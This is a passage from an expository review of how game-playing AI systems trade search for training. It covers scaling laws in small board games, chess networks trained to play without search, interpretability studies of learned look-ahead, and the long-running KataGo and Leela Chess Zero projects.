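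So on a board this small, training can replace almost all of the search, but it takes a lot of compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the player will be used, because training happens once while search uses compute on every move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that each could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices in all the positions that may come up.

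Most ratings in this research include search, so they measure the policy and the search together. But Jones's single-node results measure the policy alone, and they show that the network can absorb nearly all of the gain from search if developers can keep increasing both the network's size and its training.

### Network size and length of training

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place marbles and rotate quarters of the board to get five in a row. They rated 1,326 AI players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, all using 300 search steps per move.

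They express the results in terms of playing strength rather than Elo. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first player's expected score is γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), and the Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀(γ). A straight line on the Elo scale is then a power law in strength:

γ ∝ N^0.88 for networks of N parameters trained until they stop improving

γ ∝ C^0.55 for the best network at each amount of training compute C

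These exponents are for Connect Four, and Pentago's are almost identical. Using ten times more parameters adds about 350 Elo points, and using ten times more compute adds about 220. The trend broke only near perfect play, when the largest Connect Four players were within 10 Elo points of the solver and the game left almost no room to improve.

The two laws also imply that the best network size grows with compute C as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.62. With ten times more compute, the best network is about 4.2 times larger and trains on only about 2.4 times more positions. Neumann and Gros found that the predicted exponent fitted the sizes of the best networks at each compute budget well.

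Training that makes the best use of compute stops before the network has converged. A small network learns quickly at first because each position takes little compute to process. As it nears its plateau, each further gain in strength takes more compute, and at some budget a larger network overtakes it. The small network is still improving at that point, but training the larger network from the start with the same compute would have produced a stronger player.

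By this standard, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. If the law held for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better with the same training compute. Neumann and Gros point to the long, nearly flat ends of both programs' training curves as a possible sign of this. They also warn that the games and the type of network differ from those in their experiments, and that smaller networks choose moves faster.

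The slope depends on more than the game. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found the same kind of straight line in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with a method that uses no search. They created two-player contests by giving two agents the same levels and counting the one with the higher score as the winner.

| Game | Study | Elo gained from ten times more compute | Score against an opponent with half the compute |
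|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | about 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 60% |

Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex has the steeper slope. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. The results of Zheng and colleagues show that smooth gains with each tenfold increase in compute also occur without training on search results. Their fits held for up to 100 times more compute than the runs used to make them, but in Craftax the best network size did not always grow with compute. They conclude that a game does not necessarily have a scaling law.

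### Positions that come up often

The Connect Four networks that came very close to the solver in matches did much worse on unfamiliar positions. When Neumann and Gros tested them without search on positions from random games, the large networks' value estimates were about as inaccurate as the small networks', and every policy was far from the solver's. But on positions from self-play, larger networks were clearly more accurate.

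Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, link this difference to how often positions occur. They ranked the positions in self-play from most to least frequent and found that the frequency of the n-th position is roughly proportional to 1/n. This pattern is called Zipf's law in linguistics, where it describes word frequencies. In games it comes from the branching of the game tree. If each player has seven moves and chooses at random, each of the 7 positions after one move appears in 1/7 of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves appears in 1/49. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by seven.

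According to one theory, language models learn skills in order of frequency, and a model's size determines how many it learns. Each increase in size adds rarer skills, so it helps less than the last. The Connect Four networks behaved similarly. Their errors increased steadily as positions became rarer, even though the most frequent positions, which come early in the game, take a solver the longest to work out.

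Neumann and Gros tested the connection by changing how randomly the trained players chose their moves. This altered the spread of positions, and the gain from larger networks changed with it, even in the range where move quality stayed the same. However, the relationship was not linear as the theory predicts, and they cannot fully explain how position frequencies lead to Elo ratings.

In two other games, checkers and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds), playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. A lack of capacity cannot explain the fall, because a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. The Oware players had also not reached the highest possible strength, since players trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

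Both games remove pieces until the board is almost empty, so many different matches end in the same few positions, which become as common as openings. When Oware positions are ranked by frequency, the share from late in the game jumps to more than 80% after about the first hundred ranks. The larger networks judged these late positions more accurately than the smaller ones did, but judged openings less accurately. The largest network improved on openings early in training, then lost part of that improvement.

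Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the label for an opening changes as the players improve, while the label for a nearly finished game stays the same. A large network may settle on a solution that fits the many endings and then fail to relearn the openings. The endings matter less, since even a weak search can play them out.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Removing the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros had suspected that the way the program encoded the board was the cause. They had also seen the failure in a toy problem, where it disappeared once they accepted a new network only if it beat the old one, as AlphaGo Zero did. This test would help if forgetting is the cause, because it rejects a network that has become worse.

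Other researchers have started some self-play games from intermediate positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that one such method, Go-Exploit, learned from fewer games and played better than ordinary AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The cycle's apparent limit may therefore come partly from always starting at the opening position.

### Strong play that is not perfect

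A player can match a solver's results from the opening position and still make mistakes elsewhere. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) checked every move against a solver. Its AlphaZero program chose a best move in Connect Four 79% of the time in its own games and 59% of the time in randomly generated positions. Each of its 60 test games contained at least one mistake.

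This result is compatible with that of Neumann and Gros, though it sounds much worse. Kong and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it wins more slowly than necessary, which doesn't change the outcome of a match. They also trained for only 14,000 games, while the settings that Neumann and Gros list imply about 2.6 million.

The study's more informative comparison used Chomp, in which players take turns biting rectangular pieces out of a grid and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. On a 10×11 grid, the ordinary program chose a winning move in 47% of the positions that had one. Kong and colleagues then trained the same network with the same search, but added the solver's best moves as a further training target, and the program chose correctly all 793 times. The network was therefore large enough, and trained on enough games, to learn perfect play from the opening position, but the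 search alone had not supplied good enough training targets. In randomly generated positions, however, the improved program was right in only 29 of 35 cases. In Connect Four, adding the solver's moves helped much less, raising accuracy from 79% to 85%.

Nim is a harder case for self-play, although its solution can be stated in one line. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, the player to move can force a win. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

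Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style training learned Nim with a few heaps but failed with ten, although they expected a capable method to handle more than 50. On larger boards, the policy and value estimates were no better than guesses. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning parity, which is whether a number of ones is even or odd. In Go or chess, part of the board gives some indication of who is ahead. In Nim, hiding a single heap can make the rest useless for judging this, so a nearly correct calculation doesn't help the network.

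Researchers can build a network that computes parity by setting its weights by hand, but training fails to find those weights, especially when some labels are wrong, as they always are in early self-play. A search guided by random guesses is only reliable near the end of the game, where it can try every continuation. In principle the network could learn backwards from those endings, as in the dynamic-programming proof. But without the parity rule it has to memorise positions one at a time, and the number of positions grows too fast for that to work.

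### Learning from a very shallow search

Deeper search may not be the remedy in games where search produces poor training targets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) reports good results with almost no search. Its program evaluates the position after each legal move and trains the network to predict the best of these values. This is close to the one-move lookahead of the classical theory, with estimates in place of exact values.

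AlphaZero and a simpler program were trained on the same number of positions in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. AlphaZero's value estimates improved as its search grew from 32 to 512 simulations, but they remained less accurate than the simpler program's. In Hex, the simpler program won about 69% of its games against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, while evaluating at most 49 positions per move. In Connect Four, where it evaluated at most 7, it did slightly worse than AlphaZero.

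The classical error bounds give reason to expect instability, because the program learns from its own estimates and mistakes can build up. None of 20 training runs on either game became unstable. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that alternating turns may help, though they did not test this. An estimate that is too high for one player is too low for the other, so errors may partly cancel as they pass back through the game.

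Search still mattered in larger games. In Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-move player was weaker than an existing AlphaZero program with 200 simulations. But that program became stronger when it used the simpler method's value estimates inside its own search. A deep search may therefore be more useful for choosing moves than for producing training data. In the experiments behind the earlier scaling laws, Neumann and Gros's players evaluated about 2,000 positions during self-play for every one they trained on, so a method that replaces the deep search could considerably change how much compute each Elo point requires.

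### From small boards to harder problems

A 19×19 Hex board is ten sizes up from a 9×9 board. If each size multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by 7, the total increase would be about 280 million times, and three hours on one graphics card would become nearly 100,000 years. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only seven board sizes, and small changes in the fitted factor have large effects. When Jones rated the players only by their games against one top player, the factor was about 9.6 per size, which would multiply the compute by almost 7 billion over ten sizes.

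A program does not need perfect play to be useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess programs may keep improving indefinitely with more compute, although they became strong enough to beat any human long ago.

The small games also lack several difficulties found elsewhere. Their rules identify the winner without error, so the scaling curves include no losses from a verifier that rewards the wrong thing. A Connect Four game lasts at most 42 moves and a Pentago game at most 36, so mistakes have little time to accumulate and information about the result has to travel back through fewer moves than in a long game. Neumann and Gros had much more trouble with Oware, where games average about 100 moves, though its unusual spread of positions may also be a cause.

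The task also stays fixed within each training run. Jones trained separate networks for each board size, so the factor of 7 is the increase in compute when training starts from scratch on a larger board. The experiments did not measure how much less compute a network would need for 9×9 Hex if it had already mastered 8×8.

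## Experiments that train chess networks to play without search

Chess is too large to solve, so researchers measure how far a chess network falls short of an engine that searches, instead of how far it falls short of perfect play. Such engines are much stronger than any human and can label as many positions as a training run needs. If a network trained on those labels plays without search, its rating shows how much of the search's strength the network can reproduce in a single pass.

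### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves in about 530 million positions, which would take a single copy of Stockfish nearly 8,900 days. They then trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict the win percentage Stockfish gave a move.

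The program scores every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest score. This takes about 30 runs of the network per turn, but the program never looks ahead through a sequence of moves. Memorisation cannot explain how well it played, because new games soon reach positions that are not in the training set.

Against humans in fast games on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against bots there, and in a separate tournament between engines, it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings of humans and bots may be on different scales, and that bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They add that humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, and the network had trouble finishing games. When several moves win, they all score close to 100%, so the network may switch between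 plans without completing one. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%, so the player was not entirely free of search.

Stockfish, the teacher, was much stronger than the network. At the speed it used for labelling, it was rated 2,711 in the engine tournament and 2,713 against bots on Lichess. Its 412-point lead in the tournament implies that the network would score about 8.5% against it.

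Larger networks came closer to matching the teacher, with the three sizes rated 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. The last doubling of size added only 40 points, with an uncertainty of about 15 points on each rating. The last two results are too close together to establish a trend, but if every further doubling added 40 points, matching the teacher would take about ten more doublings, to roughly 300 billion parameters. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether size alone would close the gap.

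The training target mattered too. In tests, a small network solved 83% of puzzles when it learned a win percentage for every legal move, 78% when it learned only the win percentage of each position, and 66% when it learned only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of the difference disappeared when all three versions trained on the same number of examples. Scoring every move yields about 30 labels per position, so the first target worked best mainly because it included more of what the search had found. The Hex network that learned the full visit distribution had a similar advantage over the one that learned only the chosen move.

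Adding layers helped only up to a point. With the number of parameters held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 80% at 8 layers, 81% at 16 and 80% at 32. Too few layers was therefore probably not the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but the deeper networks were also narrower, so extra steps of computation could still help.

### The stronger networks of Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method for chess, already had better networks than DeepMind's. The project's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* compares them on Lichess puzzles rated 2,200 to 2,800. The newest Leela network, playing its policy's first choice, solved more puzzles than DeepMind's largest network, which scored every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues concede that Leela's networks play better without search, and say they wanted to test distillation, not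 build the best chess player.

Their own tournament included an older Leela network and AlphaZero, each at three levels of search.

| Network | Policy alone | One-move lookahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's policy without search comes within 180 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so the later network does in one pass most of what AlphaZero needed a search to achieve. Search still adds a great deal to Leela. From AlphaZero to Leela, the policy gained 515 points and the player with search gained 388, so the benefit of search fell only from 693 points to 566. Leela had both more training and a better network design, and these ratings don't show how much each contributed.

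The network's design also contributes to its strength. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how the network represents the relation between squares. Language models usually treat nearby words as more closely related than distant ones, but on a chessboard a bishop can link opposite corners. In a network of 6 million parameters, a suitable encoding raised the accuracy of predicting the search's move by 1.8 percentage points, a slightly larger gain than doubling the network's size would have given. Their largest network, with 243 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,347 on its policy alone and used about a thirtieth of the computation per move of DeepMind's largest network.

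The small network's rating of 2,105 may be more informative, because it is over 300 points above that of AlphaZero's policy, even though AlphaZero's network has more than four times as many parameters. Size alone therefore does not explain the AlphaZero policy's lower rating. The small network had a better design and learned from a later program's games, and either could account for the difference.

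*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) extended the design with an encoding that adapts to the position on the board. Its 191-million-parameter network reached 2,374 with its policy alone and 2,466 with one-move lookahead. An older Leela network of about the same size reached 2,096 and 2,168, respectively.

They trained with a single round of distillation. Playing the games takes the most computation in the AlphaZero method, so they reused games from an April 2024 run of Leela, played after the program's strength had levelled off. In that run, a network of about 100 million parameters had searched 600 positions per move. In early tests, students trained on games from different kinds of network were almost equally strong, which suggests that the quality of the search matters much more than the network inside it.

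The tournament did not include the 600-position teacher, so we can only guess what share of the benefit of search the new network absorbed. Both this tournament and the one by Ruoss and colleagues fix DeepMind's largest network at 2,299, so their ratings can be roughly compared. If the teacher resembled the Leela player in the earlier tournament, which was rated 2,292 without search and 2,858 with it, the new network gained about 80 of those 566 points, or 15%. Even this figure is imprecise, because the new network's rating is uncertain by nearly 40 points. But a larger and better-designed network could still learn from the same games after the teacher's own training had stopped making it stronger.

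### Calculation inside a single pass

A network that plays well without search could be recognising patterns, or it could be carrying out some of the search internally. Leela's transformers keep a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for the squares where a calculation takes place.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) took positions with one clearly best line of play and altered the network's internal numbers for one square at a time. Altering the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A small model given these internal numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

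Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that networks look ahead up to seven moves and process several lines at once, though both depended heavily on the position. Training on the results of a search can therefore teach a network to do part of the search itself, up to a limit set by its number of layers.

This calculation doesn't always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the numbers at each layer of a Leela network into the move it would have played if the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles a middle layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half end in checkmate, and 87% require a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quieter move instead. These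 positions also showed signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker than in the puzzles that the network solved.

To test whether the search had taught the network to prefer the quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. The positions had most likely never come up in the training games. Sacrifices are usually mistakes in ordinary play, so a preference for safe moves helps in most games, but it overrides the network's calculation in the few positions where a sacrifice is right.

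To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers shifted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

A network can thus fail to absorb an answer that the search finds, even when it has enough capacity to compute it. Repairing such a loss might take little computation. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so looking one move ahead would have corrected most of them.

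Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a similar error in a stronger Leela network. In one position, a queen move gives immediate checkmate, but the network assigned it a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute the mistake to the network putting too much weight on a defensive consideration involving one of the player's own pawns. The network largely evaluated its candidate moves in parallel, along separate pathways.

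Researchers can also train look-ahead directly. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a 7-million-parameter model to predict the next few moves and the positions they lead to, refining the whole sequence over 20 steps. With 100,000 training games, it reached 1,995 Elo. A network that predicted only the next move reached 1,467, and one that added a tree search of 100 simulations reached 1,469. That search was a weak baseline because it relied on value estimates learned from little data. The diffusion model also runs 20 times per move, so it is as much a different kind of search as an alternative to search. Stockfish, its teacher, was still nearly 700 points stronger. Training the model to predict future moves without the resulting positions made its choice of the next move worse.

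### Adjusting the policy for play without search

Training a policy on search results teaches it a slightly different task from playing without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) describe two mismatches in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. First, the search's visit shares show how much it explored each move, which is only an approximate guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. Second, the training games come from players that did search, so they contain few of the positions that a weaker player without search reaches.

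To remove both mismatches, they took Leela's released network and trained it further on games it played against itself without any search. In each position the network's value estimate v gives the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After a move from position s to position s′, the program calculates

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

If the player expected 0.60 before the move and the opponent expects 0.30 after it, A is (1 − 0.30) − 0.60, or +0.10. Training makes a move more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

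This process tends to collapse because a move that looks good becomes more likely, so the program plays it more often and tries the alternatives less. Without a safeguard, one line of opening moves ended up with 99.9% of the policy's probability. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows when the new policy moves away from a move that the original network rated as promising.

After 2,000 training steps, accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained 17 ± 8 Elo points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Some of that lead is probably luck, since this was the best of many versions. The small gain from removing the mismatches suggests that they don't explain much of the gap of several hundred Elo points between play with and without search, though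 a longer training run might have gained more.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but the network lost about 260 Elo points and won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original. Puzzles are unusual positions in which a sharp move wins, and a network trained only on them plays badly in ordinary positions. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how much of a search's strength a policy has absorbed. The comparison by Leela's developers and the recovery of forgotten puzzles have the same limitation, since neither involved full games.

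The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Whether the extra training corrected a mistake depended strongly on the probability that the original network had given the right move.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0 |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

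In 71% of all the failures, the right move was already the network's second choice, and training recovered 29% of these. Miłosz and colleagues call this process "near-miss promotion". Training recovered none of the 390 positions where the policy gave the right move less than 5%, so the true recovery rate for such positions is unlikely to exceed 1%. The method can reward only moves that the program plays, and the program seldom plays a move that the policy rates at 2%. The 5% threshold probably depends on the length of the run and on the penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning on language models has a similar limit.

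### A full cycle in two and a half days

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, ran the whole AlphaZero cycle from random weights on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards. In 2.5 days, for $43.20 in rental, the program played 3.25 million games and trained a network of 6.3 million parameters over 817 short generations.

Braun then rated the final network at five levels of search by playing it against Stockfish 13 with a fixed number of positions per move. The gains are calculated from these ratings.

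| Searches per move | Elo | 95% interval | Gain | Gain per doubling of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 | 41 |

The search adds 1,593 points, about 80% of which come from the first 1,000 searches. Each rating is based on only 100 games and depends on the opponent. For example, the 100-search player rated 128 points lower against a weaker version of Stockfish. With either set of opponents, the gains shrink as the number of searches increases.

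Some of the shrinkage comes from exploring several lines at once to save time. The program explored 4 lines at once at 10,000 searches and 16 at 100,000, so it chose each line without the results of the others. In a test at 1,000 searches, exploring 16 lines at once made the program about 45 points weaker.

Deeper search is thus an inefficient way to improve the teacher. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 searches per move would require about ten times as much compute for each training game and would raise the teacher by only 189 points. A better network can improve play more. Braun trained a student with 470,000 parameters, 13 times fewer than the main network, on 20 million stored positions with their search results. The student reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches per move and 2,873 with 100,000. The main network scored higher than that with only 1,000, so searching a hundred times as much did not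 make up for the smaller network.

In an earlier test, another student trailed its teacher by 176 points when both used 25 searches per move and by 258 when both used 250. Search can correct some of a policy's errors, but here the extra search helped the better policy more.

Braun's attempts to reduce search show that more accurate training targets can produce weaker networks. One version of the program predicted which positions needed a deep search and searched the others shallowly. For about the same total effort, its targets agreed better with those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun's explanation is that a shallow search mostly repeats what the policy already proposes, so the network learns little from the resulting target, even if it is accurate.

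By the end of the run, the cycle had nearly stopped producing gains, even though search was still finding much better moves than the policy proposed. In a late continuation lasting more than nine hours, the average rating with 64 searches per move rose from 2,374 to 2,377. The training games used up to 600 searches per move, which, judging by the table, corresponds to a rating of about 2,800, over 1,100 points above the policy alone. The published figures for this continuation all include search, so the policy on its own may still have been improving slowly.

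It is unclear from the experiment why the network stopped improving. A larger network that started from the final one matched its strength but did not surpass it, though Braun tried this only briefly. Braun suggests trying even larger networks, deeper search in the training games, more new games per training step, and keeping old games for longer. The 6-million-parameter network that Monroe and Chalmers trained on Leela's games reached a rating of 2,105 on its policy alone. That rating comes from a different pool and may not be comparable with Braun's 1,658, but it suggests that a network this small can learn a better policy from a stronger teacher.

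### One round or many

All of these experiments except Braun's have only one round of training. Stockfish never changed in response to what DeepMind's networks learned, and Leela's games came from a finished run. The single-round experiments show how much a network can learn from a fixed teacher, but not how much the teacher improves by using the new network.

The full Leela engine played over 100 Elo points better with Monroe and colleagues' network than with the older network of similar size. A better policy and value estimate therefore still helped an engine that was already among the strongest in the world. Monroe and colleagues did not train another network on games from the improved engine. Leela's developers also compared two of their networks with the same design and found that reinforcement learning had considerably improved the policy's accuracy on the hardest puzzles. This suggests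 that further rounds of training can help without a larger network, though the evidence comes only from puzzles.

Estimating the absorbed share over many generations requires ratings of both the policy and its teacher in each generation. Braun's study comes closest to providing them. Braun regularly rated the network without search and with 64 searches per move, and both ratings rose over the run, whose last 337 generations all used the same network size. But the training games used several hundred searches per move, and Braun does not report the program's strength at that level in each generation.

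More rounds with search might also correct mistakes that Miłosz and colleagues could not. A tree search gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. With the constant that Braun's program uses, an untried move to which the policy gives a probability of 2% would have a bonus of 0.73 after 600 visits, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1 and a certain loss −1. The search will try the move long before then, and if the move wins, most of the later visits will go to it. Training on that result should then raise the next network's probability for the move well above 2%. But this happens only if such a position comes up in the training games, and the forgotten puzzles suggest that many important ones never do.

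## Records of self-play programs that have run for years

Most experiments on small games and chess networks take hours, days or weeks. Two open-source projects, KataGo (which plays Go) and Leela Chess Zero, have kept the cycle going for years on computers lent by volunteers. Their developers wanted the strongest possible player, so they changed the program whenever they saw a way to improve it. The records show how far these projects have got, but it is much harder to tell from them what caused each gain.

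### KataGo's 157-day run

KataGo's longest run before it opened to volunteers, called g170, lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included 157 days of training, most of them on about 46 GPUs. The ratings below come from KataGo's own history and from games with 1,200 visits (search simulations) per move. A block is a group of layers. GPU-days are calculated from the number of GPUs in use at each stage, and the last column shows the rating gain per doubling of GPU-days.

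| Training day | Network | GPU-days so far | Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks | 21 | −1,184 | – |
| 1.75 | 10 blocks | 49 | −280 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | 210 | 512 | 377 |
| 38.5 | 20 blocks | 1,279 | 1,293 | 300 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 4,890 | 1,687 | 204 |
| 145.5 | 40 blocks | 6,201 | 1,690 | 9 |
| 157 | 40 blocks | 6,730 | 1,919 | (learning rate cut) |

By day 145, KataGo's run appeared to be finished. Four weeks of self-play had added only 3 points, and experiments with outside data had given mixed results. The developers then cut the learning rate in two steps, to a seventh of its previous value, and the 40-block network gained 229 points in under two weeks. A 30-block network gained 260. The developers attribute these gains to the learning rate, not the outside data. A high learning rate keeps the weights moving too much to settle on fine distinctions,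 so the networks had probably been getting useful training targets for weeks but couldn't fully learn from them. A flat rating curve is therefore weak evidence that further self-play can't improve a network. Developers can't keep cutting the learning rate for more gains, however, because a network with a very low rate learns slowly from new games.

The project also kept training its smaller networks after larger ones had taken over self-play. The 10-block network was rated −280 when it played its last training games and reached 300 with further training. The 15-block network rose from 512 to 935. Both could still improve a lot when the developers replaced them, which fits Neumann and Gros's finding that the most efficient use of compute is to switch to a larger network before the smaller one converges. The gains came from both longer training and the better games of later networks, and the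 ratings do not show how much each contributed.

Network size mattered more as the run went on. Around day 47 the 40-block network led a 20-block network by 60 points, and by day 117 it led by 158, although both could learn from the same growing collection of games. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of sizes in KataGo's records, but it favors the larger network, because both players had 1,200 visits and the larger one needed more time to complete them.

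### Better training methods

KataGo's developers improved the training between runs. The first serious run, in February 2019, lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs and reached barely superhuman strength. The second run passed that strength after three and a half days on at most 28 GPUs and stopped after 19 days. A later run, g170, passed the second run's final strength in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs.

The second run used at most 532 GPU-days and finished slightly ahead of a strong network from ELF OpenGo. According to the announcement of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for more than a week, which is at least 14,000 GPU-days. The GPUs were not identical, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 25 times.

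Some of the improvements let the network learn more from each game without a deeper search. For example, KataGo also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end. The ownership map shows which parts of the board were won and lost, which is much more information than a single win or loss gives about a game of 200 or more moves. When the second run and g170 had each trained a 15-block network for 7.5 days, the g170 network was 185 points stronger.

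### Strength and the logarithm of computation

KataGo's author, David Wu, proposed a rule of thumb for gains like these in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, posting as lightvector. Wu wrote that in many games Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, the computing time per move or the size of the model. Wu suggests treating all three as forms of one underlying quantity, computation, with learned knowledge as "a cached form of computation".

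If the rule were exact, every doubling would add the same number of points, but in g170 the gain per doubling fell from 740 to 204 before the flat month. The high learning rate may explain part of this decline. From day 38.5 to the final network, including the learning-rate cuts, the average gain is 261 points per doubling, not far below the 300 of the preceding stage. That average is somewhat inflated, since the day 38.5 network might also have gained from a lower learning rate.

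The idea of cached computation implies that training and search should be able to substitute for each other, as they did in Jones's Hex experiments. KataGo's developers estimate on the site of the later public run that doubling a network's speed, which lets it search twice as much in the same time, adds around 150 to 250 Elo. Doubling the training added about the same amount in the later stages of g170. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks and the training figure includes changes in network size.

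### Six years of donated games

KataGo's public run, kata1, started on 28 November 2020 from where the earlier g170 run ended, and was still active in late 2026. By then 1,520 volunteers had contributed 106 million training games, nearly four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its longer training run. The latest network was also the strongest with a reliable rating, so the program was still improving after six years, during which its developers changed almost every part of it.

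| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A 60-block network takes over self-play | Larger network |
| March–May 2022 | Search recognises positions reached by different move orders | Better search |
| March 2023 | First b18 network in the run | New design |
| June 2023 | New outputs for moves and for the network's own errors | Training targets |
| May 2024 | First b28 network | Larger network |
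| April 2026 | A 40-block network from outside the run joins self-play | Larger network, extra data |
| August 2026 | Self-play moves to transformers | New design |

The b18 network was about as strong as the 60-block networks and faster to run. Doubling speed is worth 150 to 250 rating points, so a network that is twice as fast and equally strong per visit is a substantial improvement, even though a rating graph based on equal visits would not show it. The b28 network ran about as slowly as the 60-block networks, but early tests suggested that it would beat b18 even when both had the same time. Wu had delayed switching to the 60-block networks because he did not consider the first ones strong enough to justify the extra computation.

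In 2026, KataGo's progress seems to have been limited more by how its networks were trained than by the amount of self-play. In March a contributor released a stronger b28 network trained mostly on KataGo's existing public games, but with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors. In September, after the move to transformers, the developers reported that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training. In both cases, as at the end of g170, the games contained more than the current networks had learned.

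Wu's rule also explains why waiting for more games has become unattractive. In one week in late 2026, volunteers uploaded about 408,000 games, above the run's average. At that pace, doubling the total would take five years. If each doubling adds 200 points and nothing else changes, KataGo would gain about 40 points a year. A better network design can arrive within months and makes every later game more valuable.

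The kata1 run had no control that kept the old network, targets and search for the same six years, so it does not show how far the cycle would have gone without outside improvements. All its ratings were also measured with search, so they do not show how much of the search's improvement each generation absorbed.

### Leela's change to transformers

Leela Chess Zero separates generating games from training on them more clearly than KataGo does. The project's *Networks and Runs* describes official runs, lasting up to half a year, in which each new network generates the games for the next. Contributors then train other networks on the finished games in a few weeks at most, and these are usually stronger than the official networks. Contributors can try many training settings, use the games in any order and aim only at strong play, while an official network must also produce useful training games.

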